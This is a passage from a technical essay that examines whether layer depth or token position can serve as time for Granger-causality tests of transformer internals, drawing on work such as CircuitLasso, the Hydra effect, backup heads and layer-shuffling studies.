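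The left side is the variance that remains in head j after accounting for its own value one layer earlier. The right side also accounts for head i. Mechanistic Validity's *C03 — Transfer Entropy* has the same structure but uses entropies instead of variances.

### A head has no earlier value

The formula uses the value of head j at layer l+k−1, but each head exists at only one layer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Head 5 of layer 8 and head 5 of layer 9 share a number, but their weights are separate, and they may do unrelated things.

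The numbering of heads within a layer is also arbitrary. If a programmer swapped heads 5 and 6 of layer 8, along with their weights, the network would compute exactly the same function. But head 5 in layer 9 would have a different supposed past, so its Granger score could change. The score therefore cannot measure influence inside the network, since it depends on how the heads are numbered.

Without a real past to condition on, the formula tests only whether head i helps to predict head j. Suppose both heads respond to the same feature of the text, Z, and each also responds to a feature of its own:

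A_i = Z + U and A_j = Z + V

Suppose A_i = Z + U and A_j = Z + V, where Z, U and V are independent with variance 1, and head j ignores everything that head i writes. The variance of A_j is 2, and knowing A_i reduces it to 1.5, which gives a Granger causality of ln(2/1.5), or about 0.29, but overwriting head i would leave head j unchanged. If the test included Z, the remaining variance would be 1 with or without A_i, and the score would correctly be zero.

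*Mechanistic Validity* warns that common inputs from the residual stream can make the Granger test misleading, and recommends confirming its results with interventions. But the paper also suggests that transfer entropy can show which of two heads informs the other when both read from the same place. This works only if the test measures what both heads read.

The framework's guide to interpreting the scores has a related problem. According to Mechanistic Validity, a high score from X to Y and a low one from Y to X indicate a real flow from X to Y, while high scores in both directions suggest a shared input. But if X is a head in layer 5 and Y is a head in layer 9, the reverse test needs a value of Y from below layer 5. Y has no such value, so the asymmetry comes from the layer order that the researcher put in.

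Another part of the framework, Mechanistic Validity's *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy*, uses a score that doesn't require a history for each component. The score is the conditional mutual information I(Y; X | Pa(Y) without X), where Pa(Y) contains every component that could influence Y. This is a reasonable way to use depth, because the layer order determines which components belong in Pa(Y).

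Determinism limits this version too. X is computed from the token vectors and components in lower layers. If the set includes all of those, they already determine X, so X adds nothing and its score is zero, but if any are left out, they can act as hidden common causes. Estimation is also difficult because the framework's example command uses 40 prompts, and a linear regression with a constant and 39 unrelated predictors can fit any 40 values exactly.

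Unlike a head, the residual stream at position t exists at every layer, so h(l−1,t) is the earlier value of h(l,t). A researcher could treat positions as the variables and layers as the time steps, then test whether h(l−1,s) improves the prediction of h(l,t) once the states at all other positions in layer l−1 are known. This test would follow the order of computation and account for the complete past. It would measure what one position adds to another at a given layer, but not which head adds it.

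### A new law at every layer

Even if earlier layers provide a proper past, each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, so the relation between layers 4 and 5 differs from the relation between layers 5 and 6. Pooling these steps can hide an influence, so the Granger test in Mechanistic Validity estimates each layer separately over many texts. This amounts to a separate regression for each pair of layers, with depth used only to set the direction of influence.

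Looped models are an exception because they send the states through the same block of layers several times. A block of 2 layers run 8 times, for example, applies 16 layers of computation using the weights of 2. Each head runs again on every pass, so it has earlier values of its own, and the function that links one pass to the next stays the same.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studied four of these models on 256 grade-school mathematics problems. It found that each pass tends to go through a sequence of stages similar to the one an ordinary model spreads over its whole depth. Three of the models, Huginn-0125, a retrofitted Llama and Parcae, quickly settled into a fixed cycle. Each layer in the block approached its own constant state, and its attention pattern stopped changing. The fourth, Ouro, kept drifting even after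 many passes.

Input injection, which feeds the original input back in at every pass, helps a looped model settle. Blayney and colleagues found that in randomly initialised models, most designs were stable with it and none without it. For a lag-based test, the injected input is a common cause that acts directly on every pass. The states from the previous pass are therefore no longer a cut by themselves, and the test has to include the input as well.

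Once a model's state repeats exactly from one pass to the next, its own past predicts it perfectly, so transfer entropy from every source is zero. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) proves a broader result. After a looped model reaches a fixed point, skipping further passes changes nothing, and measurements on those passes don't constrain how the model got there. In the paper's tests, 64 small looped models all scored 100 per cent on problems of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy on longer problems ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Measurements on the later passes could not be used to rank the models by their accuracy on the longer problems. Useful measurements therefore have to come from the passes before convergence, which may be few.

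The same weights can also do different amounts of work on each pass. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained looped models to follow an eight-step path through a graph, using either eight or six passes. Decoding the model's answer after every pass showed that the six-pass model advanced at an irregular speed, since it had to fit eight steps into six passes. So a looped model updates its state by the same rule on every pass, but one pass may not correspond to one step of the task.

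### Regression with the layer order imposed

Depth is more useful as a constraint on a regression than as the time axis of a lag-based test. CircuitLasso, which Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, introduced, uses it this way. The method records the activations of chosen components over many prompts and predicts each component from those that come before it in the network. X holds the activations, and A(i,j) is the weight on the arrow from component i to component j. CircuitLasso chooses A to minimise:

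‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ Σ |A(i,j)|, where A(i,j) = 0 unless i comes before j

The first term is the prediction error, and the second is the lasso penalty, which pushes small weights to exactly zero and leaves a sparse graph. The order runs from lower to higher layers and, within each layer, from attention to the MLP.

CircuitLasso uses layer order to fix the direction of every arrow, so its regression cannot draw one from a later layer to an earlier one, and no component needs a history over time. The data play no part in choosing the directions, so Yin and colleagues argue that the method also avoids a known flaw in some causal discovery methods, which succeed on artificial data by sorting variables by their variance. They describe the result as a map of dependencies and advise against reading its weights as exact causal effects. They also acknowledge that the residual stream carries contributions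 that the regression leaves out, so hidden common causes remain possible.

The evaluation used InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose true circuits are known because researchers built them in. It covered 16 synthetic tasks and one realistic one, indirect object identification (IOI), where a model has to work out which of two people receives something. Each missing or extra arrow counted as an error. The evaluation compared the method with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effects of activation patching, and with EAP-ig, a more accurate variant.

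Those true circuits are small. The synthetic ones have 2 to 8 arrows, so a graph with no arrows makes only a few errors. The table adds this empty graph for comparison, with averages calculated from the results for each task.

| Method | Errors per task, all 17 | Errors per task, 16 synthetic | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso, linear | 3.16 | 2.35 | 16.3 |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | 2.84 | 2.06 | about 60 |
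| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 2.19 | 49.1 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 3.08 | 33.7 |
| Empty graph | – | 3.31 | – |

Linear CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-ig and takes a third of the time, but it makes only about one fewer error per synthetic task than the empty graph. It did worse than the empty graph on three of the 16 tasks and tied with it on two. It found about 23 of the 53 true arrows in these tasks and added about 7 false ones. EAP-ig failed to beat the empty graph on three tasks and EAP on seven. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that the methods are comparable than that any of them recovers circuits well.

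The averages also imply that CircuitLasso and EAP-ig each made about 16 errors on the IOI task, compared with about 12 for EAP, so the ranking on the small synthetic circuits may not hold for larger ones.

Yin and colleagues also used the method to remove gender bias from a classifier that predicts professions from biographies. On Gemma-2-9B, it selected features in 107 seconds, compared with 908 for an intervention-based method, and the resulting classifier was more accurate (81.5 against 77.1 per cent). This experiment used features from a single layer, so it doesn't test the layer order.

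### Eating before hunger

CircuitLasso can also use sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in a layer's states that tend to represent one concept. Yin and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small on 8,551 sentences from a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical English. Each layer had 32,768 features, and the method linked features in neighbouring layers.

Some concepts persisted through several layers. For example, a feature for words ending in "-self" had counterparts in every layer from 8 to 12. Features therefore come closer than heads to having earlier states, although each layer's dictionary numbers them differently, so a researcher has to match them across layers.

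One arrow in the graph ran from a feature for eating in layer 8 to a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 9. Yin and colleagues call such paths anti-causal, because people normally get hungry before they eat. The next arrow ran from the layer 9 hunger feature to an eating feature in layer 10, and they present it as an example of cause and effect.

Both readings confuse the order of computation with the order of events in the world. An arrow from layer 8 to layer 9 means that one feature's activation helps predict another's. It does not describe how eating and hunger are related in the world. A reader who learns that someone ate can infer that the person was hungry, and a network can make the same inference from effect to cause. The first arrow is therefore not backwards as a description of the network, and matching the order of events does not make the second arrow more trustworthy.

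Either arrow could also be false because CircuitLasso averages each feature over all the tokens in a sentence, which removes the order of the text. In "The hungry boy ate", an eating feature at "ate" in layer 8 cannot affect a hunger feature at "hungry" in layer 9, because attention never passes information to an earlier position. But after averaging, the sentence contributes only one number for each feature, and the regression can still link them.

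Averaging may also explain some of the links that Yin and colleagues consider spurious. Their graph connects hunger in layer 11 to "-self" in layer 12, and they attribute this link to the two concepts occurring together in sentences such as "He said that himself was hungry." In that case, the sentence is the common cause of both. Keeping the positions separate would let a researcher rule out links between positions that no path connects, but it would multiply the number of variables.

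### How much the order of layers matters

The layer order guarantees that effects cannot go backwards, but it does not guarantee that each layer depends much on the one before. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) measured this dependence in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* by deleting single layers or swapping neighbouring ones in trained GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy without further training.

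Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less harm than deleting one of them. Lad and colleagues took this as evidence that some operations are commutative, meaning they give the same result in either order. The order of these middle layers is therefore partly arbitrary.

Rearranging a longer run of layers does more damage. In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) shuffled layers 15 to 25 of the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 6.2 to 9.1, which means the geometric mean of the probability the model gave the actual next token fell by about a third. They nonetheless describe the impact as surprisingly low.

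They then ran neighbouring layers in pairs, giving both layers in each pair the same input. Pairing layers 4 to 29 also raised perplexity to 9.1 and cut the number of successive steps from 32 to 19. Groups of three worked less well. The order of distant layers therefore matters more than the order of neighbours.

How much layer order matters also depends on the task. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) ran the middle layers in random order, in reverse and in parallel. Performance declined gradually in most tests, and random order did better than reverse. But running the layers in parallel failed on mathematical word problems, which may need one layer to build on another's result.

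In *LayerShuffle* (2024), shuffling all the layers of a vision transformer reduced its image classification accuracy from 82.61 per cent to 0.13 per cent, about the level of chance. Training with random layer orders raised accuracy on shuffled layers to 62.77 per cent, but lowered accuracy in the normal order to 75.22 per cent. How well a transformer tolerates shuffling therefore depends partly on training, and the results from the middle layers of language models do not extend to every transformer.

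Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured dependence between layers more directly, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer and recorded how much the contribution of each later layer changed, where a layer's contribution is what it adds to the residual stream. If c(l) is the normal contribution of layer l and c̄(l) its contribution after the skip, the measure is:

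‖c(l) − c̄(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖

One experiment skipped individual layers and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed, taking the largest change over all positions and prompts so that a rare but strong dependence would still show up. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed later contributions substantially. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on other layers, even though the second-half layers were about as important for the final prediction. The second-half layers seem to adjust the prediction mostly independently of one another, so ranking them by depth has little causal meaning.

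Csordás and colleagues also tested how much each layer affects later tokens by skipping it only at earlier positions. For most layers in the second half, this changed almost nothing at later positions. The causal graph contains arrows from these layers to later positions, but in the trained model these connections have little effect. The measurements used ten mathematics problems, so they could have missed rarer uses of the upper layers.

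Csordás and colleagues also checked whether later steps of a problem happen in later layers. In a simple arithmetic example, all the tokens of the calculation stayed important until about the middle of the network, with no sign that later steps used deeper layers. The result for a two-step factual question was less clear. Across larger sets of questions, models did not use more depth for harder problems. Layer number is therefore a poor guide to the order of the stages in a model's reasoning.

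### Designs that change the order

Which layers, or parts of layers, can affect each other depends on the architecture. In Pythia, as in the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, attention and the MLP within a layer run in parallel. Lad and colleagues note that Pythia's first MLP therefore depends only on the current token. CircuitLasso's usual ordering would still allow an arrow from attention to the MLP in the same layer, although these architectures have no such connection.

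The Staggering Transformer also removes the direct connection between neighbouring layers within a step. As Calvo González and colleagues describe it, layer k at step t reads the output of layer k−2 from the same step and the output of layer k−1 from the previous step. Layers k−1 and k can therefore run at the same time, even though layer k has the higher index.

Depth is attractive as a time order because the states of each layer form a cut between the layers below and those above, but sharing a key-value cache between layers can remove that cut. Suppose layer 3 computes keys and values from the states of layer 2, and layer 4 reuses them to save memory. A state h(2,s) can then affect h(4,t) through the shared cache without passing through any state of layer 3. All arrows still point upwards, but H(3) no longer captures everything from the lower layers that can affect layer 4, so the test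 must also include the shared keys and values.

If lower layers read a cache that higher layers filled, as in the Feedback Transformer, layer depth no longer guarantees the direction of causation. Even when the text is fixed, the top layer at one token can affect the bottom layer at the next.

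## What do residual connections do to the idea of a lag?

A researcher who uses layer depth as time has to choose a lag, the number of layers between a cause and its effect. A lag of one layer is enough for whole residual stream states. But most research on circuits concerns individual attention heads and MLPs, and the residual stream carries each one's output to every later layer, so the effects of a head or MLP can arrive after any number of layers.

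### Every output reaches every later layer

Count attention and the MLP as one sublayer each, so that a model with 32 layers has 64 sublayers. Let c(k) be what sublayer k adds to the stream at position t. Applying the layer equations repeatedly gives the stream after sublayer k:

r(k) = h(0,t) + c(1) + c(2) + … + c(k)

Sublayer k+1 reads the sum of the token's vector and every earlier sublayer's output, each with a weight of one. An attention sublayer also reads the same kind of sum at earlier positions.

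Sublayer 2 therefore has a direct connection from one earlier sublayer, sublayer 3 from two, and sublayer 64 from 63. Together that makes 1 + 2 + … + 63 = 2,016 direct connections. In a plain chain, where each sublayer reads only the output of the one before, there would be 63. (In models that run attention and the MLP of a layer in parallel, 32 of the 2,016 drop out.)

Of these connections, 63 have a lag of one sublayer, 62 have a lag of two, and so on up to a single connection with a lag of 63. The average lag is about 22. A one-lag regression on component outputs would cover 3 per cent of the connections, and a five-lag regression would cover 15 per cent. Covering all of them would take 63 lags, the whole depth of the network.

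Older outputs also do not fade with distance. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) trained small models in which a factor α below one multiplies the stream at a chosen layer. If such a factor applied at every sublayer, an output k steps old would be weighted by α^k. With α = 0.9, an output from 20 steps back would shrink to about an eighth of its original size, and effects would have a typical lag. A standard transformer has α = 1 throughout. Each sublayer rescales the stream before reading it, but this shrinks old and recent outputs by the same factor.

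An output can still disappear if a later sublayer adds its negative to the stream. Csordás and colleagues compared the direction of each layer's contribution with that of the existing stream in Llama 3.1 70B. Through much of the first half of the network, the contributions tended to point against the stream, which suggests that these layers erase earlier content. Around the middle, the pattern reversed and layers began to strengthen existing content. How long an output lasts therefore depends on what later layers have learned to do with it.

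Csordás and colleagues tested which of the possible connections matter by subtracting one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer in turn, without letting the change spread any further. The strong links were scattered and did not necessarily join nearby layers. When they measured only later tokens, the links were sparse, as expected if mechanisms use a few particular layers to copy information between positions.

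In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) used the same sum to score connections without intervening. Because the stream is a sum, the input to a head or MLP splits into one term per earlier component, and the size of each term is that connection's score. They then cut components off from later attention or later MLPs in Pythia models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters and measured how much prediction worsened. Within each layer, the rank correlation between the scores and the drop in prediction quality was 0.72 to 0.96.

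A large contribution can be irrelevant to the task. Chen and colleagues compared prompts for the IOI task with matched prompts that lack it. Components of the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 were among the main contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the prompts without the task. Components in layer 0 contributed about as much on both sets.

### Connections and paths

Influence can pass from one sublayer to another directly or through any selection of the sublayers in between, so ten intervening sublayers give 2^10 = 1,024 paths. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) introduced this way of counting for image classifiers. A network of n residual blocks has 2^n paths from input to output, because a path can either go through or bypass each block. For 64 sublayers, that is about 18 billion billion paths, not counting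 those through other token positions.

The lengths of these paths follow a binomial distribution, so most paths pass through about half of the blocks. In a network with 54 blocks, Veit and colleagues calculated that more than 95 per cent of paths pass through 19 to 35 of them. Deleting one block removes half of all paths, but for almost any block this made no noticeable difference to accuracy. Deleting any layer of VGG, an older design without bypasses, reduced its accuracy to chance. With ten blocks deleted, the residual network kept only about a thousandth of its paths, but its error rate stayed around 20 per cent.

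During training, most of the signal that adjusts the weights came from paths shorter than the typical one, because the signal shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passed through. In this network, which has 110 layers in its 54 blocks, the paths that supplied most of the signal were only 10 to 34 layers deep.

*On residual network depth* (2025) develops the same view mathematically and likens extra depth to extra experts in an ensemble. But counting paths doesn't measure how much influence travels along each one. A block applies a nonlinear function to the whole sum it receives, and that function generally doesn't split into one term per path. A researcher therefore can't treat the paths as separate causes, measuring their effects one by one and adding them up.

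### Two small examples

Including many lags does not fix a lag-based test, because the residual stream also makes the test's result depend on which other quantities are taken as known. Two examples with Gaussian variables show this. The improvement in prediction is again ½ ln(variance before / variance after), now in nats (about 1.44 bits each).

In the first example, the stream contains x, head A adds a to it, and a later head B reads the sum and outputs it unchanged:

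h = x + a, and B = h

Let x and a be independent, each with variance 1. If nothing else is known, B has variance 2, and knowing a reduces this to 1, so A's output improves the prediction of B by ½ ln 2, or 0.35 nats. If h is known, B has no uncertainty left, so A's output adds nothing. If only x is known, B has variance 1 and knowing a removes all of it, so the improvement is infinite. In all three cases, raising a by one unit raises B by one unit.

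If B's output also contained independent noise with variance 1, the three scores would be 0.20 nats with nothing known, 0.35 with x known, and still zero with h known. The lack of randomness is therefore not the only reason for the zero. Conditioning on h tests whether A affects B by some route that avoids h, and A can affect B only by changing h.

Now let B read only x, and let A write a noisy copy of x into a direction of the stream that B ignores:

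B = x, and a = x + noise, where the noise has variance 0.1

Knowing a reduces the variance of B from 1 to 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. The improvement is ½ ln 11, or 1.20 nats, more than three times the score of the head that did affect B. Yet overwriting a with any value leaves B unchanged. Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they train a simple function to read a fact from a state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that the fact may be in a part of the state that later computation never uses.

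| What the test takes as known | A's output is part of what B reads | A copies x where B does not read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 nats | 1.20 nats |
| x | infinite | 0 |
| The whole stream before B | 0 | 0 |
| Change in B when a rises by 1 | 1 | 0 |

The test ranks the two heads in the wrong order if we condition on nothing, and conditioning on the whole stream makes them indistinguishable. Only conditioning on x gives the right result in both cases, because x is the common cause and is not on the path from A to B.

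This choice is harder in a real transformer, where including everything A reads leaves a with no variation of its own. The first example avoids this by making a independent of x, as if A had brought in information from an earlier position that the test leaves out. A suitable set of known quantities has to include the common causes, exclude whatever carries A's effect to B, and still leave a free to vary. Such a set may not exist, and a researcher needs the causal graph to look for one. An intervention avoids this problem by changing a directly.

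### The stream changes its subject

In a lag-based test, the obvious choice for a token position's own past is its residual stream in lower layers. But the stream holds the current token's vector at the bottom of the network, and at the top the model uses it to predict the next token.

Lys and colleagues located the change by converting the state after each layer into the nearest token in the vocabulary. One of their texts, a Wikipedia article on the Fourier transform, contains the words "musical chord into the". In Gemma-2-2B, the state at "chord" gave "chord" or "chords" up to layer 10, "itself" in layers 11 to 17, and "into", the next word, from layer 18 on. The state at "musical" gave "musical" until layer 20, then "instrument", which is plausible but is not the next word in the text.

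Across 1,000 Wikitext sequences, the states of Gemma-2-2B went from matching the current token to matching the next one at around layer 17 of 26. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed a similar change at other depths. Lys and colleagues found no sharp switching layer, and tokens in the same text switched at different depths. Between matching the current token and matching the next, many states matched unrelated tokens, including fragments of program code. The method shows which token's vector a state resembles, but a state can also hold much other information.

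This matters most when a researcher reduces each state to a single number. Suppose the number measures how strongly the state at position t points towards the next token. In Gemma-2-2B it would be low for most of the network and then rise. The low early values would barely help predict how far it will rise on a given text, so controlling for them would explain little of the rise. Any component whose output correlates with the rise could then appear to cause it, even if that component only responds to the same words. If the number instead measures how strongly the state points towards the current token, it fades at the depth where the prediction forms.

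Conditioning on the whole state h(l−1,t) avoids this problem because the state includes information about both tokens. But the relationship between one layer and the next still changes around the switch, which is another reason not to pool layers. The switch also means that states at neighbouring positions can relate to the same word. An upper state at "chord" and a lower state at "into" both relate to "into", so they can correlate strongly even though, on a fixed text, neither affects the other.

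### Total and direct effects

Interventions do not need a variable's own past, but the residual stream complicates them too. Overwriting a component's output removes the original output from the final sum and may change what every later component that reads the stream computes. McGrath and colleagues define the direct effect as the change in the prediction when all other components keep their original outputs, and the total effect as the change when everything downstream recomputes.

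Only components at the last position can affect the next-token prediction directly, since information from earlier positions has to be moved there by an attention head. Early layers tend to have large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they influence the output through later layers. The last layers have mostly direct effects.

McGrath and colleagues found that removing a layer usually had a smaller total effect than direct effect in their model, a member of the Chinchilla family, even though the damage could have spread to later layers. On 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named athlete plays, they patched one layer at a time at the last position. They measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the score of the model's preferred token before and after the patch.

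When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. They called this the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the preferred token, also lowered it less once an attention layer that supported the token was gone.

At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two mechanisms together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. A component with a direct effect of 1 would therefore have a total effect of about 0.3. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line through the direct effects accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in the compensation, and almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs. The designers trained the model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot explain the compensation.

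Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour when they removed single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They measured self-repair as the head's direct contribution to the correct token's score minus the drop in that score when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, and removing a helpful head sometimes raised the score.

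Perhaps 30 per cent of the repair came from normalisation alone. Before the final prediction, the model divides the stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

If the score is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the score falls by 0.51 and regains 0.20, for a net loss of 0.31. For this reason, even a head in the last layer of a Pythia model can appear to have a backup, although no attention or MLP comes after it.

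When a component is removed, the weights of later layers stay the same, and each later component applies its usual function to a different sum. Words such as "repair" misleadingly suggest that later layers detect the damage and respond to it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues from four instruction-tuned models and the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small that compensation is a fixed coefficient already present in the intact model. On this account, removing a component is a coarse intervention, one point on a scale of possible changes to its output.

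### Backups and interactions

Compensation by other components can almost hide a real cause. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small favours "Mary" over "John", and three heads called name movers help write the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The model's margin for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backup heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

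Confirming the name movers is hard, and so is finding the backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activations, the same gradients and the same effect when removed alone, so a score built from these measurements must rate them equally. A lag-based test has even less information, because it only observes the intact network.

Their own method removes the name movers first, then looks for heads whose removal now does more damage. It reached an AUC of 0.941, so a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave about 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of these name movers.

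*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) traces such failures to the residual stream. When a researcher overwrites any component, the stream still carries other information around it, and later layers combine that information nonlinearly with the component's output. The component's effect therefore depends on what the rest of the network is doing. For example, suppose an output is 1 if either of two components is active and 0 if neither is. Switching one on while the other is off raises the output by 1, but switching it off while the other is on changes nothing.

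They measured both kinds of effect for each head, using IOI prompts and altered prompts with no repeated name. For one name mover, head 9 of layer 9, inserting its original output into a run on the altered prompt raised the margin by 2.575. Replacing its output in a run on the original prompt lowered it by only 0.294. The interaction is the difference, −2.281. This head ranks first of 144 heads by the first measure but twelfth by the second, which is the total effect of removing the head.

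A negative interaction alone does not show that a head is a backup. Four of the known backup heads behave like name movers and have negative interactions, but three of those four had about the same effect with or without the name movers. Another backup, head 2 of layer 10, had an interaction close to zero, yet its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were absent.

Replacing the outputs of more heads can do less harm than replacing fewer, because groups of heads interact. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the margin by 3.68, while replacing only those of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit lowered it by 4.75. Replacing the remaining heads lowered the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by about 1.08 when the circuit had also been replaced, because without the circuit those heads push towards the wrong name.

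### A search that allows for compensation

Trying every combination of heads would reveal all interactions, but the number of combinations doubles with each added head. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, propose a search that needs less computation, based on an idea from the philosophy of causation. In the example that illustrates it, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle would not have broken without Suzy's throw.

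In a transformer, the facts to hold fixed are the outputs of components downstream of the one being tested. *Slaying the Hydra* calls these components witnesses and keeps them at their original values so that they cannot compensate. The result is the total effect if there are no witnesses, and only the direct effect if every downstream component is a witness. The method averages over many choices between these extremes. It requires only the causal graph, since a witness can be one layer above the component or twenty.

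On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using witnesses reverses a misleading ranking that put the backups above the name movers. The name movers' score rises from 0.14 to 1.16, while the backups' score falls from 0.74 to 0.60.

JuntaLearner, the search program built on this idea, also removes heads in sets, so that a head and its backup can be removed together. It starts with large sets and moves to smaller ones, using the damage each set causes to learn which heads to include. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues tested it on five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each circuit by the performance lost when it is removed, the performance kept when everything else is removed, and the damage to its own task minus the average damage to other tasks. The averages give extra weight to small circuits.

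| Method | Lost without the circuit | Kept by the circuit alone | Loss minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Removing one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP-ig | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner only matches single-head removal on average. The tuned version does better, but its scores are inflated because they come from the best of 24 to 76 settings for each task and measure. The clearest practical gain is speed on the largest model, where JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for single-head removal.

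None of the three standard settings uses witnesses, so they contributed less to these results than readers might expect from the IOI example. Holding all eligible witnesses fixed lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it made circuits more specific to their task but worse on the other two measures. Starting with large sets and shrinking them helped on all three models, so most of the benefit seems to come from removing heads together.

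## Can token position stand in for time?

People read and write text in order, so token position is the most natural candidate for time. The causal mask supports this choice because it prevents any position from affecting earlier ones. This guarantee also holds during decoding, unlike the one for layer depth.

Treating token position as time also lets researchers run lag-based tests on single components, such as attention heads. A head exists at only one layer, so it has no values at earlier layers. But it runs at every position with the same weights, so its outputs along the text form a series. The activations of a sparse autoencoder feature form one too.

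On a fixed text, however, position orders many states that have no effect on each other. On a grid of 3 layers by 3 positions, 27 pairs of states lie at different positions, but a path links only nine of them. Of the other 18 pairs, nine have both states in the same layer, and nine have the state at the later position in the lower layer. Depth did better, with paths linking 18 of the 27 pairs in different layers.

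### A series without effects

When the text is fixed, two states in the same layer never affect each other. A lag-based test across token positions in one layer can therefore find only shared causes, either in lower layers or in the text.

Suppose a text is a random sequence of two tokens, 0 and 1, and x(t) is the token at position t. One unit in layer 1 records the current token, and an attention head in the same layer copies the previous one:

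A(t) = x(t) and B(t) = x(t−1)

Then B(t) = A(t−1) at every position, and the transfer entropy from A to B is one bit, the maximum. But the head reads layer 0, so overwriting A at any position leaves B unchanged. As in the earlier example, A and B have a hidden common cause, which here is the text. This case is realistic because many trained models contain heads that attend to the previous token.

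Conditioning on the target's own past does not account for its memory here, because B(t−1) has no effect on B(t). If a head responds to the topic of a document, its outputs will correlate over hundreds of tokens because the topic stays the same, even though no output influences the next.

If the model generated the text, a state can affect later states in the same layer through the sampled tokens. A test can block this path by conditioning on the tokens, which leaves only shared causes to explain any dependence between those states.

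### Attention has no longest lag

To find real effects, a test has to take its source from a lower layer than its target, for example by checking whether h(l−1,s) helps predict h(l,t). The test also needs a maximum lag, and with full attention only the length of the whole text is safe.

In a text of 1,000 tokens, the states of one layer have 500,500 direct connections to the states of the next. Their average lag is 333 tokens, and a test that stops at a lag of 20 tokens covers 4 per cent of these connections. Sliding-window attention limits the lag only within a single layer.

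The lag also changes with the text. A head that looks up the last mention of a name may attend five tokens back in one document and 500 in another. A regression with a separate coefficient for each lag would spread this one mechanism over hundreds of coefficients, possibly leaving none of them significant.

A token's state in one layer affects its state in the next at a lag of zero token positions, and all of the MLPs' computations also act at zero lag. Layer order gives the direction of these simultaneous effects, so a causal test that treats token position as time also needs the layer index.

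### Why states along a text stay similar

States in the same layer correlate over long distances even though they do not affect each other. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured this with an autocorrelation function:

c(τ) = average of φ(T−τ) · φ(T)

Here φ(t) is the state of one layer at position t, shifted and scaled to have mean zero and average squared length one. T is a reference position and τ is the lag in tokens. A value of 1 means the two states are always the same, and 0 means they are no more similar than expected by chance.

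In Gemma 2 9B, autocorrelation falls more slowly with distance in deeper layers. Cagnetta and Acevedo attribute this to deeper layers representing more abstract properties of the text, which stay constant for longer. For instance, a topic can last for pages, while the word changes at every step.

This was tested on an artificial language whose hidden structure was known. Each sentence starts as one symbol, which a fixed set of rules replaces with a pair of symbols. Each of those is replaced with another pair, and after five rounds there are 32 tokens. A symbol one level above the tokens produces two of them, a symbol two levels up produces four, and so on.

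Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a five-layer transformer on these sentences. In layer 4, the autocorrelation fell in steps, at the distances where the stretch governed by each hidden symbol ended. The model's lasting record of those symbols accounted for 55 to 95 per cent of the measured values, depending on the lag. Each step appeared during training when the model learned the matching level of the hierarchy. The experiment used one grammar and one training run.

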